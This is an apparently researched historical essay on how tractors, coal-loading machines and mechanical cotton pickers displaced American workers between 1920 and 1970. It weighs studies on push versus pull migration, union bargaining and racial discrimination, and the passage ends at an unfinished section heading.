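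The people who moved to farms tended to go to hilly districts. Counties with an average slope 10 percentage points steeper tended to have a 5% larger farm population in 1935. Farms in these districts used more family labour but did not hire more workers, and the value of the vegetables families grew for themselves rose faster than elsewhere. Boone and Wilse-Samson conclude that people went there for shelter and food rather than wages. The mechanised farms could have grown vegetables too, but their owners decided who could live on them. Farm residents who owned their homes were much less likely to leave the county than tenants, and farm populations fell most where tenancy was common.

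Among men who lived off farms in 1930, about 19% of Black men and 8% of white men had moved to a farm by 1935. Two-thirds of the Black men who moved to farms from outside the South went to southern farms, the opposite direction from the Great Migration to northern cities.

The slope of a county's land had no such effect on its population in any other decade between 1860 and 1940, so something about the Depression was responsible, but it is less certain that machines were. Smooth counties had larger farms that sold more of their output and hired more labour, so falling crop prices may have hit them harder whether or not they had tractors. Boone and Wilse-Samson get similar results when they allow for the mix of crops, the weather and government payments to farmers, but they say that slope stands for a whole way of farming and cannot show the effect of one more tractor.

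This finding qualifies the optimistic account of the tractor. Factories and offices absorbed farm workers quickly after 1945, when jobs were plentiful, but much more slowly in the 1930s, when displaced workers moved into subsistence farming instead.

### Where the studies disagree

Eisner finds that farm workers in tractor counties were less likely to have a job in 1930, while French finds no such effect in 1920. The dates may explain the difference, since tractors were still rare in 1920 and the men were ten years younger. French's measure also includes all farm equipment, and his sample extends well beyond the Midwest.

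Their results for children are harder to reconcile. In Eisner's Midwest, farm boys exposed to tractors had less schooling, earned lower wages and were more likely to farm. In French's sample, farmers' sons from counties with more machinery earned higher wages and were no more likely to farm. They may also have had about half a year more schooling, though that estimate is imprecise. The wage results conflict partly because Eisner included men who farmed for themselves and so reported little or no wage income, whereas French compared wages only among men working outside farming. This difference does not resolve the conflict over schooling.

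Neither study found that men displaced by farm machinery moved to another county in greater numbers, and the displaced workers in French's study took poorly paid work near home. The farm worker who lost his place to a tractor and went to the city for a better job therefore seems to have been the exception.

Machines appear to have accounted for only a small part of the movement out of farming before 1920. French calculates, very roughly, that they explain at most 9% of the moves between 1910 and 1920. This agrees with Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, who found that pull, the attraction of work outside farming, dominated until 1920. Their 2009 draft reported that pull dominated on average over the whole period since the nineteenth century, while the published version distinguishes between earlier and later decades.

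French's 9% and Olmstead and Rhode's 27.3% are compatible because they measure different things. French counted men who left farming in one decade because of new machinery. Olmstead and Rhode counted the labour that farms no longer needed after 50 years, including that of people who would have left anyway and young people who never started farming.

### Who got the new roles

None of these studies counts the tractor drivers, mechanics or dealers. The evidence suggests that tractors created far fewer jobs than they removed, and that few of the new jobs went to displaced workers.

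The farmer or a member of his family often drove the tractor. Government studies found that one of the tractor's main attractions was that a farmer could get his work done on time without relying on hired help. Some owners also worked for their neighbours, as the owners of portable threshing machines had done in England. In 1940 about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draught animal, a larger share than in the 1920s. Olmstead and Rhode think this partly reflects the growth of contractors who ploughed for others. Hired workers seldom had the money or credit to buy a tractor and become contractors.

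Repairing tractors created a little work. Extra repair and maintenance between 1944 and 1960 came to about 100 million hours a year, the equivalent of 50,000 full-time workers. Over the same years, tractors saved about 18 hours of field work and animal care for every additional hour of repairs. Farmers probably did much of the repair work themselves.

Farmers' spending on tractors gives an upper limit on the jobs that tractors created off the farm. In 1955 farmers spent about $2.2 billion: $0.7 billion on new machines, $1.1 billion on fuel and lubricants, and $0.4 billion on repairs and maintenance. If all of it had gone to wages at $4,000 a year, about what a factory worker then earned, it would have paid for 550,000 jobs, or roughly one for every three that the tractor had removed by 1960. The true ratio must have been well below that because some of the money went to profits, rents and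 taxes, although the estimate leaves out the implements that tractors pulled and the tractors that factories exported.

By 1939 tractor factories had more wage-earners than all other makers of farm equipment combined. But apart from Ford, the successful tractor companies had started out making other farm machinery, so some of these jobs replaced older ones in the same firms.

Farm workers do not seem to have moved into factories in large numbers. In Eisner's data, men from counties with more tractors who had worked on farms in 1910 were less likely, relative to their neighbours, to work in manufacturing in 1940. Men from those counties who had worked outside farming were more likely to. If tractors did bring factory jobs to these counties, people who worked outside farming were better placed to get them.

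Young people took the new roles on farms. Eisner argues that this was because they had the skills, citing interviews that the Minnesota Historical Society collected in the 1980s. In one, a speaker says that the young farmer is no better at farming than his father but "a lot better at playing the game". The speaker was referring to cash-flow statements, marketing advisers and soil samples, which have little to do with the tractors of the 1920s. Inheritance is at least as likely an explanation. A farmer's son could expect to inherit a farm that now needed fewer workers and earned more for each of them, while a hired worker's son had no farm to inherit, even if he could drive a tractor well.

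## Coal-loading machines and American miners, 1920–1970

Unlike farm labourers, who had no say in whether a farmer bought a tractor, coal miners had a strong union, the United Mine Workers of America. Its leaders accepted machines in return for higher pay, pensions and health care. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bituminous Coal Stoppage, 1939* (1939), the soft (bituminous) coal industry employed 705,000 people at its peak in 1923. The bureau's *Wage Chronology* (1973), which counts only production workers, gives 657,000 for 1923 and 120,000 for 1970.

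### The hand loader and the machines that replaced him

Most American mines used the room-and-pillar method, in which miners dug separate rooms into the seam and left pillars of coal to hold up the roof. Each miner ran his own room and largely set his own pace. He earned a rate per ton, which under the 1939 union contract covered drilling, blasting, cleaning the coal, loading it into cars and propping the roof with timber. Myers (2008), in *Deindustrialization and the Decline of Community in the Coalfields*, quotes a former miner who recalled that a good loader shovelled 16 to 20 tons a day.

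Machines took over this job one task at a time, starting with undercutting. Miners had used picks to cut a slot along the bottom of the seam so that the coal would fall when they blasted it. By 1913 machines with a chain blade cut half of the country's soft coal. *Coal Mechanization and Migration from McDowell County, West Virginia, 1932-1970* (Myers 2001) reports that these machines raised output in West Virginia from 3 to 4.5 tons per miner per day. They also increased the need for hand loaders, because there was more coal to shovel.

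Loading machines came next. The pit-car loader of the early 1920s was a conveyor that carried coal from the mine floor to the top of the car, so miners still shovelled coal but did not have to lift it as high. The mobile loader removed the need to shovel. In the most successful version, which the former miner Joseph Joy patented in 1919, two mechanical arms swept the broken coal onto a conveyor. Later models ran on caterpillar tracks and could move easily from room to room.

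The continuous miner, introduced in 1948, both cut and loaded coal. It tore coal from the face, the exposed end of the seam, with a ripper bar, so mines that used one no longer had to undercut, blast and load in separate steps. By the early 1970s continuous miners produced 56% of underground coal.

Myers reports that ten men with a continuous miner could produce three times as much coal as thirty men with loading machines. That is a ninefold gain per worker at the face, but the gain for the whole mine was much smaller because men still had to haul the coal, support the roof and repair the machines. In 1950 *Fortune* put the cost of a ton at $5.28 with hand loading, $3.79 with loading machines and $3.16 with a continuous miner.

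Loading machines also saved less labour than their rapid spread suggests. Fisher and James (1955) report in *Postscript* that the share of coal loaded by machine rose from 31% in 1939 to 73% in 1951, while daily output per underground worker rose by only 24%. The industry's productivity roughly doubled in the 1950s.

The machines created new jobs for operators, helpers, electricians and mechanics. In 1945 the Olga No. 1 mine in McDowell County, West Virginia, had 28 men for nine loading machines, about three for each. In the 1950s, according to The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Coal Mine Mechanization*, roof bolting replaced the wooden supports that got in the machines' way. Roof bolters, who secure the rock overhead with long steel bolts, took over the work of supporting the roof, which had been part of every hand loader's job.

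A hand loader's skill with explosives was of little use in running a continuous miner, and few loaders had trained as electricians. During the Second World War, coal companies tried to get good electricians and machine men excused from military service, which suggests that these workers were hard to replace.

### How many jobs went to machines, and how many to oil and gas

The table's figures for 1939 to 1951 come from Fisher and James. The 1920 row combines employment from the 1939 bulletin with output from Myers. The 1970 row comes from the *Wage Chronology* and counts only production workers.

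| Year | Workers | Output (million tons) | Tons per worker per year | Tons per worker per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 640,000 | 569 | 890 | – |
| 1939 | 422,000 | 395 | 940 | 5.3 |
| 1944 | 393,000 | 620 | 1,580 | 5.7 |
| 1947 | 419,000 | 631 | 1,510 | 6.4 |
| 1951 | 373,000 | 534 | 1,430 | 7.1 |
| 1970 | 120,000 | 597 | 4,980 | – |

The yearly figures also depend on how many days the mines worked, which averaged 178 in 1939 and 278 in 1944.

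Most of the early decline in mining employment came from lost coal sales. Between 1920 and 1939 output fell by 31% and employment by 34%, so the number of workers needed for each ton hardly changed. Employment had already dropped to 406,000 in 1932, when loading machines were still confined to the northern coalfields. Between 1947 and 1970 output fell by only 5% but employment fell by about 70%, so nearly all of the later job losses came from mines needing fewer workers per ton.

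The growth of surface mining, in which power shovels and bulldozers strip away the ground above the coal, was another reason. Surface mines produced 22% of output in 1947 and 44% in 1970, and each surface worker produced more than twice as much as an underground worker.

Coal was also losing many customers to oil and gas, but output fell only slightly after 1947 because power stations were burning more coal. Coal supplied 78% of the fuel for locomotives on the main railways in 1939 and 31% in 1951. Across all the markets where it competed directly with other fuels, its share fell from 57% to 43%.

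Fisher and James's figures allow a rough comparison of the two causes. If coal had kept its 1939 share of those markets, Americans would have burned about 150 million more tons in 1951. At that year's output per worker, mining the extra coal would have added about 105,000 jobs. Higher output per worker saved labour equal to about 127,000 jobs over the same period. By this reckoning, competition from other fuels eliminated nearly as many jobs as machines and surface mining did. The effects overlap, because the industry would presumably have lost even more customers without the cheaper coal from the new machines.

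Coal sales recovered in the 1960s as power stations bought more, and output rose steadily after 1961. Employment was still 7% lower in 1970 than in 1961, because the extra output required less labour than the machines saved.

### The 1950 agreement

John L. Lewis, the union's president from 1920 to 1960, thought the industry had too many mines and too many miners. In 1923 the editor of the union's journal, who often spoke for him, proposed to close 4,000 mines and "force 200,000 miners into other industries". Lewis explained how this could happen in his 1925 book, *The Miners' Fight for American Standards*. If the union kept wages high and equal everywhere, mine owners would have to buy machines to compete, and those who could not afford them would close. The remaining miners could then earn more.

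Some members disagreed. At the union's 1934 convention, a delegate proposed that it oppose all mechanised mining. Lewis shouted "You can't turn back the clock!" and the motion failed.

Lewis also wanted employers to pay for pensions and health care. During a strike in 1946 the federal government took over the mines and agreed to create welfare funds. In 1947 the mine owners accepted a single fund and paid ten cents into it for every ton of coal.

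Mine operators paid into the union's welfare fund by the ton, which gave the union a reason to welcome machines. If union mines produced 400 million tons a year and paid 30 cents on each, the fund would receive $120 million, or $300 each for 400,000 miners and $600 each for 200,000. Revenue from a payroll tax would have fallen as jobs disappeared.

In 1949, as demand for coal fell, mine owners stopped paying into the fund and it ran out of money. About 370,000 miners went on strike in February 1950. The largest companies, led by George Love of Pittsburgh Consolidation Coal, had decided that working with Lewis was better than trying to break the union. A strong union could prevent local strikes and impose the same labour costs on their smaller rivals. The large companies formed the Bituminous Coal Operators' Association to bargain jointly with the union.

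The March 1950 settlement raised pay by 70 cents a day, increased the payment to the fund from 20 to 30 cents a ton, and gave the union control of the fund. An amendment in January 1951 raised pay by another $1.60 a day.

In return the union would not resist machines, but sources differ on whether the contract said so. David (*Mechanization Agreement*, 2024) writes that the contract authorised extensive mechanisation. Price (*The Impact of the Mechanization of the Coal Mining Industry*, 2008) found no mention of machines in the text that the union published in 1951. Myers describes an implied understanding between Love and Lewis, which fits the published text better than David's account does.

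Price calls the deal probably the most important reason for the decline of West Virginia's economy and population, but this doesn't fit the timing well, because machines already loaded 69% of the country's soft coal in 1950. The agreement did more to bring labour peace, which helped large companies win long-term customers and pay for new equipment.

### What the miners who stayed gained

The miners who kept their jobs did well at first. By January 1952 they earned an average of $86.99 a week, about $20 more than factory workers and more than any other major group of industrial workers. Their pay had risen 264% since 1939, while the cost of living had risen 90%. The miners' welfare fund paid pensions and medical bills, and in the 1950s it opened its own hospitals in the coalfields. Before 1945 union miners had only patchy health cover, often from a company doctor, and no pensions.

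Some of these gains did not last. The *Wage Chronology* lists no new wage agreement between December 1958 and March 1964, and some miners went on unofficial strike over the terms of the 1964 deal. Price cites research from the early 1970s showing that miners had fallen behind workers in the car and steel industries.

The fund's income fell with coal output, so its trustees cut benefits. In 1962 they ruled that a miner could draw a union pension only if he retired from a union mine. Men who had lost union jobs and gone to work in non-union mines lost their pensions, however long they had belonged to the union. Two years later the union sold the hospitals at a loss of $14 million.

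Mining did not become safer, either. Deaths per hour worked showed no downward trend after 1950. Continuous mining machines threw up clouds of coal dust, and thousands more men developed black lung, a disease caused by breathing it. For years the union's doctors did not recognise that mining caused the disease.

### What the union did for those who lost their jobs

The fund's rules allowed it to help miners with lost wages, and Myers argues that it could also have paid for retraining or moving costs. The fund did none of this, although it paid unemployed miners' medical bills for a time.

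In a 1959 interview Lewis said that younger men went "by the tens of thousands into other industries", while some older men got by with help from relatives or public assistance. According to his biographers, Lewis had expected jobs to disappear more gradually. Miners who lost their jobs also left the union, so they had no union vote to press for more help.

Tony Boyle, a later union president, defended the policy before a Senate committee in 1969, saying that coal mining would have disappeared without machines. Some evidence suggests that refusing machines would not have saved many jobs. The Kay Moor mine in West Virginia loaded coal by hand until it closed in 1962, and the Peerless mine in McDowell County, which never bought a continuous miner, closed in 1960. But two mines are weak evidence, and Kay Moor was running out of room to expand.

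Boyle's argument also does not explain why the fund gave so little help to displaced miners. Myers, drawing on the historian Curtis Seltzer, notes that the industry's profits rose through the 1950s and 1960s. Mine owners would have resisted a higher payment per ton, but they could perhaps have afforded one, and the union did not press them for it.

### McDowell County, West Virginia

For many years McDowell County produced more coal than any other county in the United States. The table shows how the county's underground workforce changed, based on the state mining reports that Myers collected.

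| | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1955 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick miners and hand loaders | 10,480 | 5,017 | 4,535 | – | – |
| Loading-machine crews | 155 | 545 | 743 | – | – |
| Conveyor crews | 493 | 507 | 857 | – | – |
| Cutting-machine crews | 614 | 719 | 923 | – | – |
| General labour | 6,120 | 6,788 | 8,754 | – | – |
| All underground workers | 17,862 | 13,576 | 15,812 | 7,846 | 7,118 |
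| Output (million tons) | 25.7 | 25.0 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 14.8 |

Between 1940 and 1950 the county lost 5,945 pick miners and hand loaders and gained 1,261 machine-crew jobs, about one for every five lost. General labour grew by 2,634, but that category probably included many men whose work had nothing to do with the machines, as well as electricians and mechanics. Machines did not cause all of the hand-loading losses, because output also fell by a fifth over the decade.

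The change could be much sharper at a single mine. Olga No. 2, at Caretta, had 503 hand loaders in 1940. In 1945 it had none, and 37 men worked on loading machines. Output had fallen by a third, so the mine would have needed only about 330 hand loaders in 1945. Even by that count, the machines removed about nine hand-loading jobs for every loading-machine job they created.

Some displaced miners moved into the new roles. At Peerless, Myers found that many of these roles went to existing hand loaders and cutters, while many pick miners lost their jobs. The mine had 132 pick miners in 1940 and none by 1945.

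The largest loss came between 1950 and 1955, when the number of underground workers halved while output stayed level. Price and Myers use different statewide counts, but both show that West Virginia lost about 60% of its mining jobs between 1950 and 1960.

Machines probably caused less of the county's loss than these figures suggest. American mines operated an average of 261 days in 1945 but only 183 in 1950, partly because of strikes, so many of the men on the 1950 payroll were working only part of the year. Fisher and James concluded that mine owners preferred to employ fewer men for more days, and some of the jobs lost after 1950 had been part-year jobs.

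Lost markets played a larger part in the late 1950s. Between 1955 and 1960 the county's output fell by 29% and the number of underground workers by 9%. Over the whole decade, about two-thirds of the job losses came from mines needing fewer workers per ton and one-third from lower output.

### Moving to Cleveland and Columbus

McDowell County's population fell from 98,887 in 1950 to 50,666 in 1970. Many of those who left went to factory cities in the Midwest, especially Cleveland and Columbus, Ohio. Usually one young man went first and found work, then helped relatives and friends follow. When Peerless closed, many of its miners went to Columbus, where some took jobs with the Joy company, which made coal-loading machines.

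The best evidence on how miners fared after moving away is the sociologist John Photiadis's 1970 study of West Virginians in Cleveland, which Myers describes. Nearly all the men had been miners. After some difficulty finding work, most earned more than people who had stayed in West Virginia.

But their fortunes varied. Some settled in a poor district on the west side of Cleveland, where weekly wages could be high but steady jobs were scarce. Those who had moved to the suburbs had higher yearly incomes, and about 60% had finished high school, compared with about a third in the poor district. Only about 5% of the suburban group had been skilled workers before leaving West Virginia, so most of the skilled men had learned their trade in the city. About 60% had been in Cleveland for more than ten years.

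These comparisons probably overstate what a displaced miner gained by moving. Migrants tended to be young and to come from better-off families, and the Cleveland sample left out those who failed in the city and went home. Some migrants had never worked in a mine. In one West Virginia valley, people usually left at about the time they finished high school, so they were starting work rather than losing mining jobs. None of these studies linked the same miners' records before and after they lost their jobs, as French did for farm workers.

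### Those who stayed

The farm workers in French's study usually found another job near home, though often a poor one. McDowell County had few jobs outside mining, which employed about three-quarters of the county's workers in 1950 and still almost half in 1960.

Outside companies owned up to 85% of the usable land in the coalfield counties of central Appalachia, which made it hard for other employers to move in. A community leader in Harlan County, Kentucky, recalled finding three sites for a company that wanted to build a factory, but said coal companies bought the land before the company could sign a lease.

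Myers puts McDowell County's 1960 unemployment rate at 24% in his thesis but about 10% in his later dissertation. Neither rate includes people who had left the county or stopped looking for work. Some miners found other work in the county. Floyd Hendricks, who had worked at Peerless, moved between several local companies until he retired. A survey in about 1970 found that three-quarters of families in Eureka Hollow, a former coal camp, lived below the federal poverty line.

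The coal boom of the 1970s later drew some migrants back, before the mine closures of the 1980s.

### Black miners

Coal companies had recruited many Black workers from the South, and in 1950 about a quarter of McDowell County's people were Black. Myers reports that the number of Black miners in southern Appalachia fell from 42,266 in 1930 to 26,136 in 1950 and 3,673 in 1970. The number fell by 86% between 1950 and 1970, while by Price's figures the number of all miners in West Virginia fell by 65% between 1950 and 1968. The two areas are not the same, but that probably does not explain such a large difference.

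Companies often confined Black miners to hand loading and general labour, and hand loading was the first job to disappear. According to a documentary excerpt in The West Virginia Encyclopedia, foremen refused to train Black miners on the machines, and one claimed that they "would envy the machine" and work badly. The union won Black members equal protection from arbitrary treatment, but not equal hiring. Black miners were therefore less likely than white miners to be moved into the new jobs.

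Some Black miners may have left for better jobs in northern cities rather than because machines had replaced them. Migration was heavier among Black residents, with McDowell County's Black population falling by 62% between 1950 and 1970 while the rest of its population fell by 44%. But better jobs elsewhere cannot explain why so few Black miners got the machine jobs. Those who left the coalfields could also still face discrimination. In wartime Baltimore, another destination for West Virginians, employers asked for workers by race, and Black migrants found it hard to get work in the defence plants.

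### The retraining laws of 1961 and 1962

Federal help with retraining came after most of the mining jobs had gone. West Virginia's mines employed about 88,000 people in 1950 and about 35,000 by 1960. The Area Redevelopment Act of 1961 offered loans and grants to places with high unemployment and paid for training courses of up to 16 weeks. The Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 applied across the country and paid for courses of up to a year.

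Both laws covered unemployed workers in general, so total enrolment in their courses does not show how many displaced miners they reached. The most employable men may also have been the most likely to enrol, which would make the courses look more useful than they were.

The Cleveland study suggests why training alone could do little in a place like McDowell County. Most of the migrants who became skilled workers did so after reaching a city with factories that needed them. A miner who completed a course in McDowell County still had to find an employer there or move away. By 1970 county unemployment had fallen to about 8%. Coal had begun to recover, but Myers attributes the low rate to so many people leaving.

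## Mechanical cotton pickers in the American South, 1945–1970

Southern cotton pickers had no union like the miners' to bargain over machines. In 1945, people still picked almost all American cotton by hand. Machines harvested 6% of the crop in 1949 and 78% in 1964, according to *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1981). Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether the machines drove the pickers out or replaced people who had already left for better jobs.

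### Sharecropping and the hand harvest

After the Civil War many southern landowners split their plantations into small plots and farmed them with sharecroppers. The landowner provided the land, a house and usually a mule, the family provided the labour, and each side normally took half the crop. *The Cotton Plantation in Transition* (Pedersen and Raper, 1954) describes two plantations in the Yazoo-Mississippi Delta, a flat, fertile part of north-western Mississippi. On one, the owner lent larger families $50 to $75 every four weeks from March to July to live on, and took the money back when he settled accounts in the autumn. If a family's half did not cover its debts, he usually cancelled part of the balance, because a family that owed too much would leave and he would lose its labour.

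The 1910 census, cited in Persky's *Push and Pull in Migration from Southern Farms*, counted almost 400,000 tenants on plantations in the old cotton belt, most of them Black. The whole South had about 1.5 million tenants, including sharecroppers and cash renters. Alston and Joseph Ferrie traced the careers of farmers in one Arkansas county and found that some rose quickly from wage labourer to sharecropper to tenant, while others never rose at all. Moving up this way was an important means for Black farmers to get ahead before large numbers moved to the cities.

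Cotton bolls open over two or three months, so pickers went through each field two or three times. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas (2009) describes them dragging a long sack between the rows. Damp weather stained and rotted the open cotton, so landowners needed many workers nearby to pick it on dry days. Heinicke and Grove (2005), in *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization*, argue that sharecropping guaranteed them those workers and gave families a reason to pick cleanly, because they received a share of the crop.

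The same families thinned and weeded the young plants with hoes. Until the late 1950s no machine or chemical did this reliably, so a planter who bought a picking machine still needed field workers earlier in the year.

### What the picker did, and how many people it replaced

Inventors had worked on a cotton-picking machine for about a century. In the 1930s the brothers John and Mack Rust built a promising one, and people feared that it would throw millions out of work, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas. Pedersen and Raper report that the Rusts held back their patents for several years and used royalties to set up a training school for field workers. International Harvester began producing a different model commercially in 1948. Its machine pushed rotating, moistened, barbed spindles through the plants to catch the fibre and pull it out of the boll.

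Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* gives an estimate that each two-row machine replaced about 80 sharecroppers and farm workers. Pedersen and Raper's figures for two plantations allow a rough check. The more mechanised one, which they call Tractor Plantation, had eight picking machines in 1951. Machines harvested nearly 70% of its 1,650 acres of cotton, or about 1,150 acres. On the other, Mule Plantation, families picked by hand and each looked after about 15 acres. Each machine therefore did the picking of about ten families. Six of the eight machines picked only one row at a time, so a two-row model probably did the work of about 15 families. If three to five people in each family picked, that comes to between 45 and 75 people, so the estimate of 80 is a little high but roughly right.

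These people lost a season's work rather than a full year's. If the harvest lasted two and a half months, 80 pickers did as much work as about 17 people employed all year. But landowners housed so many families mainly for the harvest, and they had less reason to keep them once a machine could bring in the crop.

Cotton production did not grow to make up for the lost work. Persky cites figures showing that the hours of labour used to grow and harvest American cotton fell by 60% between 1940 and 1960, while the number of bales fell by 5%.

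### How quickly the machines spread

Picking machines spread from west to east. The table combines harvest costs from *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) with dates from *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008). Costs are in cents per pound of lint (cleaned fibre) at 1960 prices.

| Region | Machine / hand cost, 1949 | Machine / hand cost, 1964 | Machines reached 10% of the harvest | Years from 10% to 90% |
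|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 6.9 / 13.1 | 3.3 / 10.5 | 1951 | 11 |
| Delta states | 9.4 / 11.8 | 5.6 / 7.7 | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 11.1 / 10.7 | 8.0 / 8.5 | 1960 | 9 |

The Delta states here are Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Missouri, and the Southeast runs from Tennessee and Alabama to the Carolinas. Western fields were large, flat and dry, and a machine there could work about four times as many hours in a season as one in the South. In the Southeast, machine picking did not become consistently cheaper than hand picking until 1961.

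Mechanical cotton pickers spread faster than the manufacturers expected. In 1947 International Harvester estimated the whole potential market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Heinicke and Grove attribute much of the difference to rising yields. Farmers harvested 74% more cotton per acre in the early 1960s than in the late 1940s, largely because of fertiliser, and a heavier crop spread the cost of a machine over more pounds. Congress also paid for research that adapted the plant, the farming methods and the cleaning equipment to machine harvesting. By 1969 machines picked 96% of the crop, according to an International Harvester manager quoted in Invention & Technology.

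### Four estimates of push and pull

Planters insisted to Pedersen and Raper that machines had displaced nobody, but Mae Bertha Carter, a former picker whom Grove and Heinicke quote, said of the machines' arrival, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm."

*The Economics of Technological Change and the Demise of the Sharecropper* (Day, 2003; first published in 1967) was the first influential statistical study of the question, and it favoured push. It examined the Mississippi Delta using Day's method of "recursive programming", a mathematical model that works out year by year which crops and techniques a region's farmers would choose. In the model, unskilled labour was scarce in the 1940s but in surplus in the 1950s, so Day concluded that push outweighed pull in the 1950s. Hours of farm work in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi fell by 62% between 1940 and 1960, compared with 52%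 in the whole country.

In their 1981 paper, Peterson and Kislev objected that Day had left out the falling price of cotton, and noted that cotton acreage shrank by 37% between the first and second halves of the 1950s. This reduces machines' share of the blame, but growers who plant less cotton also need fewer pickers, so it does not show that better jobs drew the workers away. They also raised a serious objection to Day's model, which had Mississippi fully mechanised by 1957, when machines in fact picked only 17% of the state's crop.

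In *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (1986), Peterson and Kislev attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. They used data from 12 cotton states to jointly estimate how much labour growers wanted and how many people were willing to pick.

The 1981 version, which covers 1949 to 1964, went further and attributed the whole decline to outside wages. It estimated that each 1% rise in factory pay reduced the supply of pickers by 6.9%. Factory pay rose by about 2.3% a year, enough to shrink the supply by nearly 16% a year before pickers' wages adjusted. Cheaper machines and lower cotton prices reduced the demand for pickers, but rising yields increased it by the same amount. The 6.9% effect is very large, and because factory pay rose steadily throughout the period, the estimate may include the effects of other steady changes,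 such as better weedkillers.

The historian Donald Holley used the same framework in his 2000 book, *The Second Great Emancipation*, but replaced Peterson and Kislev's figures for hiring a machine with estimates of the cost of owning and running one. Grove and Heinicke report that he attributed 60% of the decline to industrial pay and 40% to machines. Holley agreed that most workers had left for better opportunities. He quoted the founder of a farm-machinery dealership in the Delta, who had a commercial interest in saying that the picker "did not displace workers, but did replace them".

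Grove and Heinicke (2003) reached the opposite conclusion. They studied the same 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and added the price of cotton and government programmes to limit cotton acreage. They also improved the figures for outside wages and the cost of hand picking. They averaged pay in a worker's home state and in the state to which most migrants from there had moved, then scaled it down to what factory labourers and machine operators earned. They included the cost of recruiting, transporting and housing pickers in the cost of hand picking.

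They estimated their model in four ways. The table shows how much of the yearly fall in hand-picked cotton each cause explained.

| Version of the model | Cheaper machine picking | Lower cotton prices | Higher outside wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand, with yields affecting both | 47% | 3% | 4% |
| Supply and demand, with yields affecting supply only | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| Single equation | 56% | 9% | −7% |
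| Single equation, allowing for events in each year | 65% | 17% | −4% |

The shares do not add up to 100%, mainly because rising yields had the opposite effect and the table leaves out the Soil Bank, a federal programme that paid farmers to take land out of cotton in 1956–1958 and 1964. A minus sign means that higher outside wages went with slightly more hand picking. This is implausible as a causal effect and probably reflects the difficulty of separating the effects of wages and yields.

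### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement is about yields. In their published model, Peterson and Kislev assumed, as Holley did, that heavier crops made more people willing to pick but did not make growers want more pickers. Grove and Heinicke make the same assumption in their second version, in which outside wages matter more than machines. But a grower with a heavier crop needs more picking done, so Grove and Heinicke's other three versions are more believable.

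The percentages also measure different things. Peterson and Kislev's 79% is outside wages' share of the combined effect of outside wages and machines. When Grove and Heinicke treated yields the same way, outside wages again accounted for about three-quarters of that combined effect, but only 26% of the whole decline.

The period also matters because Peterson and Kislev's published study starts in 1930, 18 years before picking machines went on general sale. They had to estimate the cost of machine picking for those years from the rates contractors charged for harvesting wheat. Their longer period also includes the Second World War, when factories and the army did draw workers off the farms.

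Pickers' pay offers a simpler test. If better jobs had pulled people away, growers should have had to pay more to those who remained. Instead, the rate per pound picked fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, after allowing for inflation. Peterson and Kislev replied that a picker in a heavier crop could gather more in an hour. Hourly pay for all hired farm workers rose by about 10% between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, but the government kept no regular record of what pickers earned per hour. The evidence on pay therefore favours the view that machines pushed pickers out, though less clearly than the fall in rates suggests.

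Grove and Heinicke's estimates have weaknesses. They measured the amount of cotton picked by hand, not the number of people picking it. Their estimate of the effect of outside wages is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a large one. The cost of machine picking per pound fell partly because yields rose, so the share they attribute to machines includes some of the effect of fertiliser.

Heinicke and Grove (2005) later made estimates for the South separately from the West, where growers relied on migrants and Mexican guest workers. Machine-picking costs in the South fell by 4% a year, which reduced demand for hand pickers by about 4.1% a year. Lower pay led some growers to keep their pickers, so machines reduced hand picking by about 3% a year. Hand picking fell by 7.2% a year overall, so machines account for 41% of the decline. Falling cotton prices account for another 24% and wages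 in other jobs for about 11%. In the four Soil Bank years, demand for pickers was about 16% lower than in other years.

After 1949, Southern farm workers were probably pushed off the land more than they were drawn away by better jobs, but machines were only one of the things pushing them. Poor cotton land in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas could no longer compete with irrigated fields in California or with synthetic fibres. In 1958 Georgia farmers planted only 43% of the cotton acreage the government allowed them. Many pickers there would have lost work even without the mechanical picker.

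### Whether the workers left first

The order of events in the 1930s and 1940s supports part of the planters' argument. Pedersen and Raper counted how many workers' houses were occupied on the two plantations they studied.

| | 1930 | 1940 | 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor Plantation | 133 | 114 | 90 |
| Mule Plantation | 87 | 60 | 56 |

Mule Plantation had no picking machines and did most of its cultivation with mules, yet it lost a larger share of its families than Tractor Plantation did. Most of the families who left Mule Plantation did so in the 1930s, when hardly any factories were hiring. Federal crop controls were probably the main reason. To raise prices, the government paid landowners to plant less cotton, and cotton acreage in the county where both plantations lay fell by a third between 1932 and 1934. Landowners were supposed to share the payments with their tenants. Persky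 points out that this gave them a reason to replace sharecroppers with wage workers, to whom they owed no share. Across the South, the number of Black tenants fell in the early 1930s, despite the lack of jobs elsewhere.

The war then created a real labour shortage. Adjusted for inflation, farm wages more than doubled between 1940 and 1946, and Delta planters told Pedersen and Raper that they could not find enough workers at the busiest times. Jerome (2020), in *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe*, describes how leading planters, officials and scientists in the Delta promoted machinery after the departure of Black farmworkers raised labour costs.

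The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a cleaner test, because it drove workers away regardless of factory wages or the price of machines. In a 2014 article, Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu compared flooded counties with similar dry counties nearby. The Black population of the flooded counties fell immediately, and most of the loss was permanent. Landowners there then modernised their farms and used more capital than those in the dry counties. They had tried to stop their workers from leaving, which suggests that they preferred cheap labour to machines as long as they could get it.

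This is good evidence that losing workers can lead farmers to mechanise, but it does not rule out that picking machines harmed the workers who were still there in the 1950s. Scarce labour in the 1940s gave manufacturers a reason to build the machines. Once the machines were cheap, they reduced the need for hand pickers faster than the pickers were leaving. The historian Gavin Wright, whom Grove and Heinicke cite, similarly describes workers as being pulled off the farms in the 1940s and pushed off in the 1950s.

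### The machine operators

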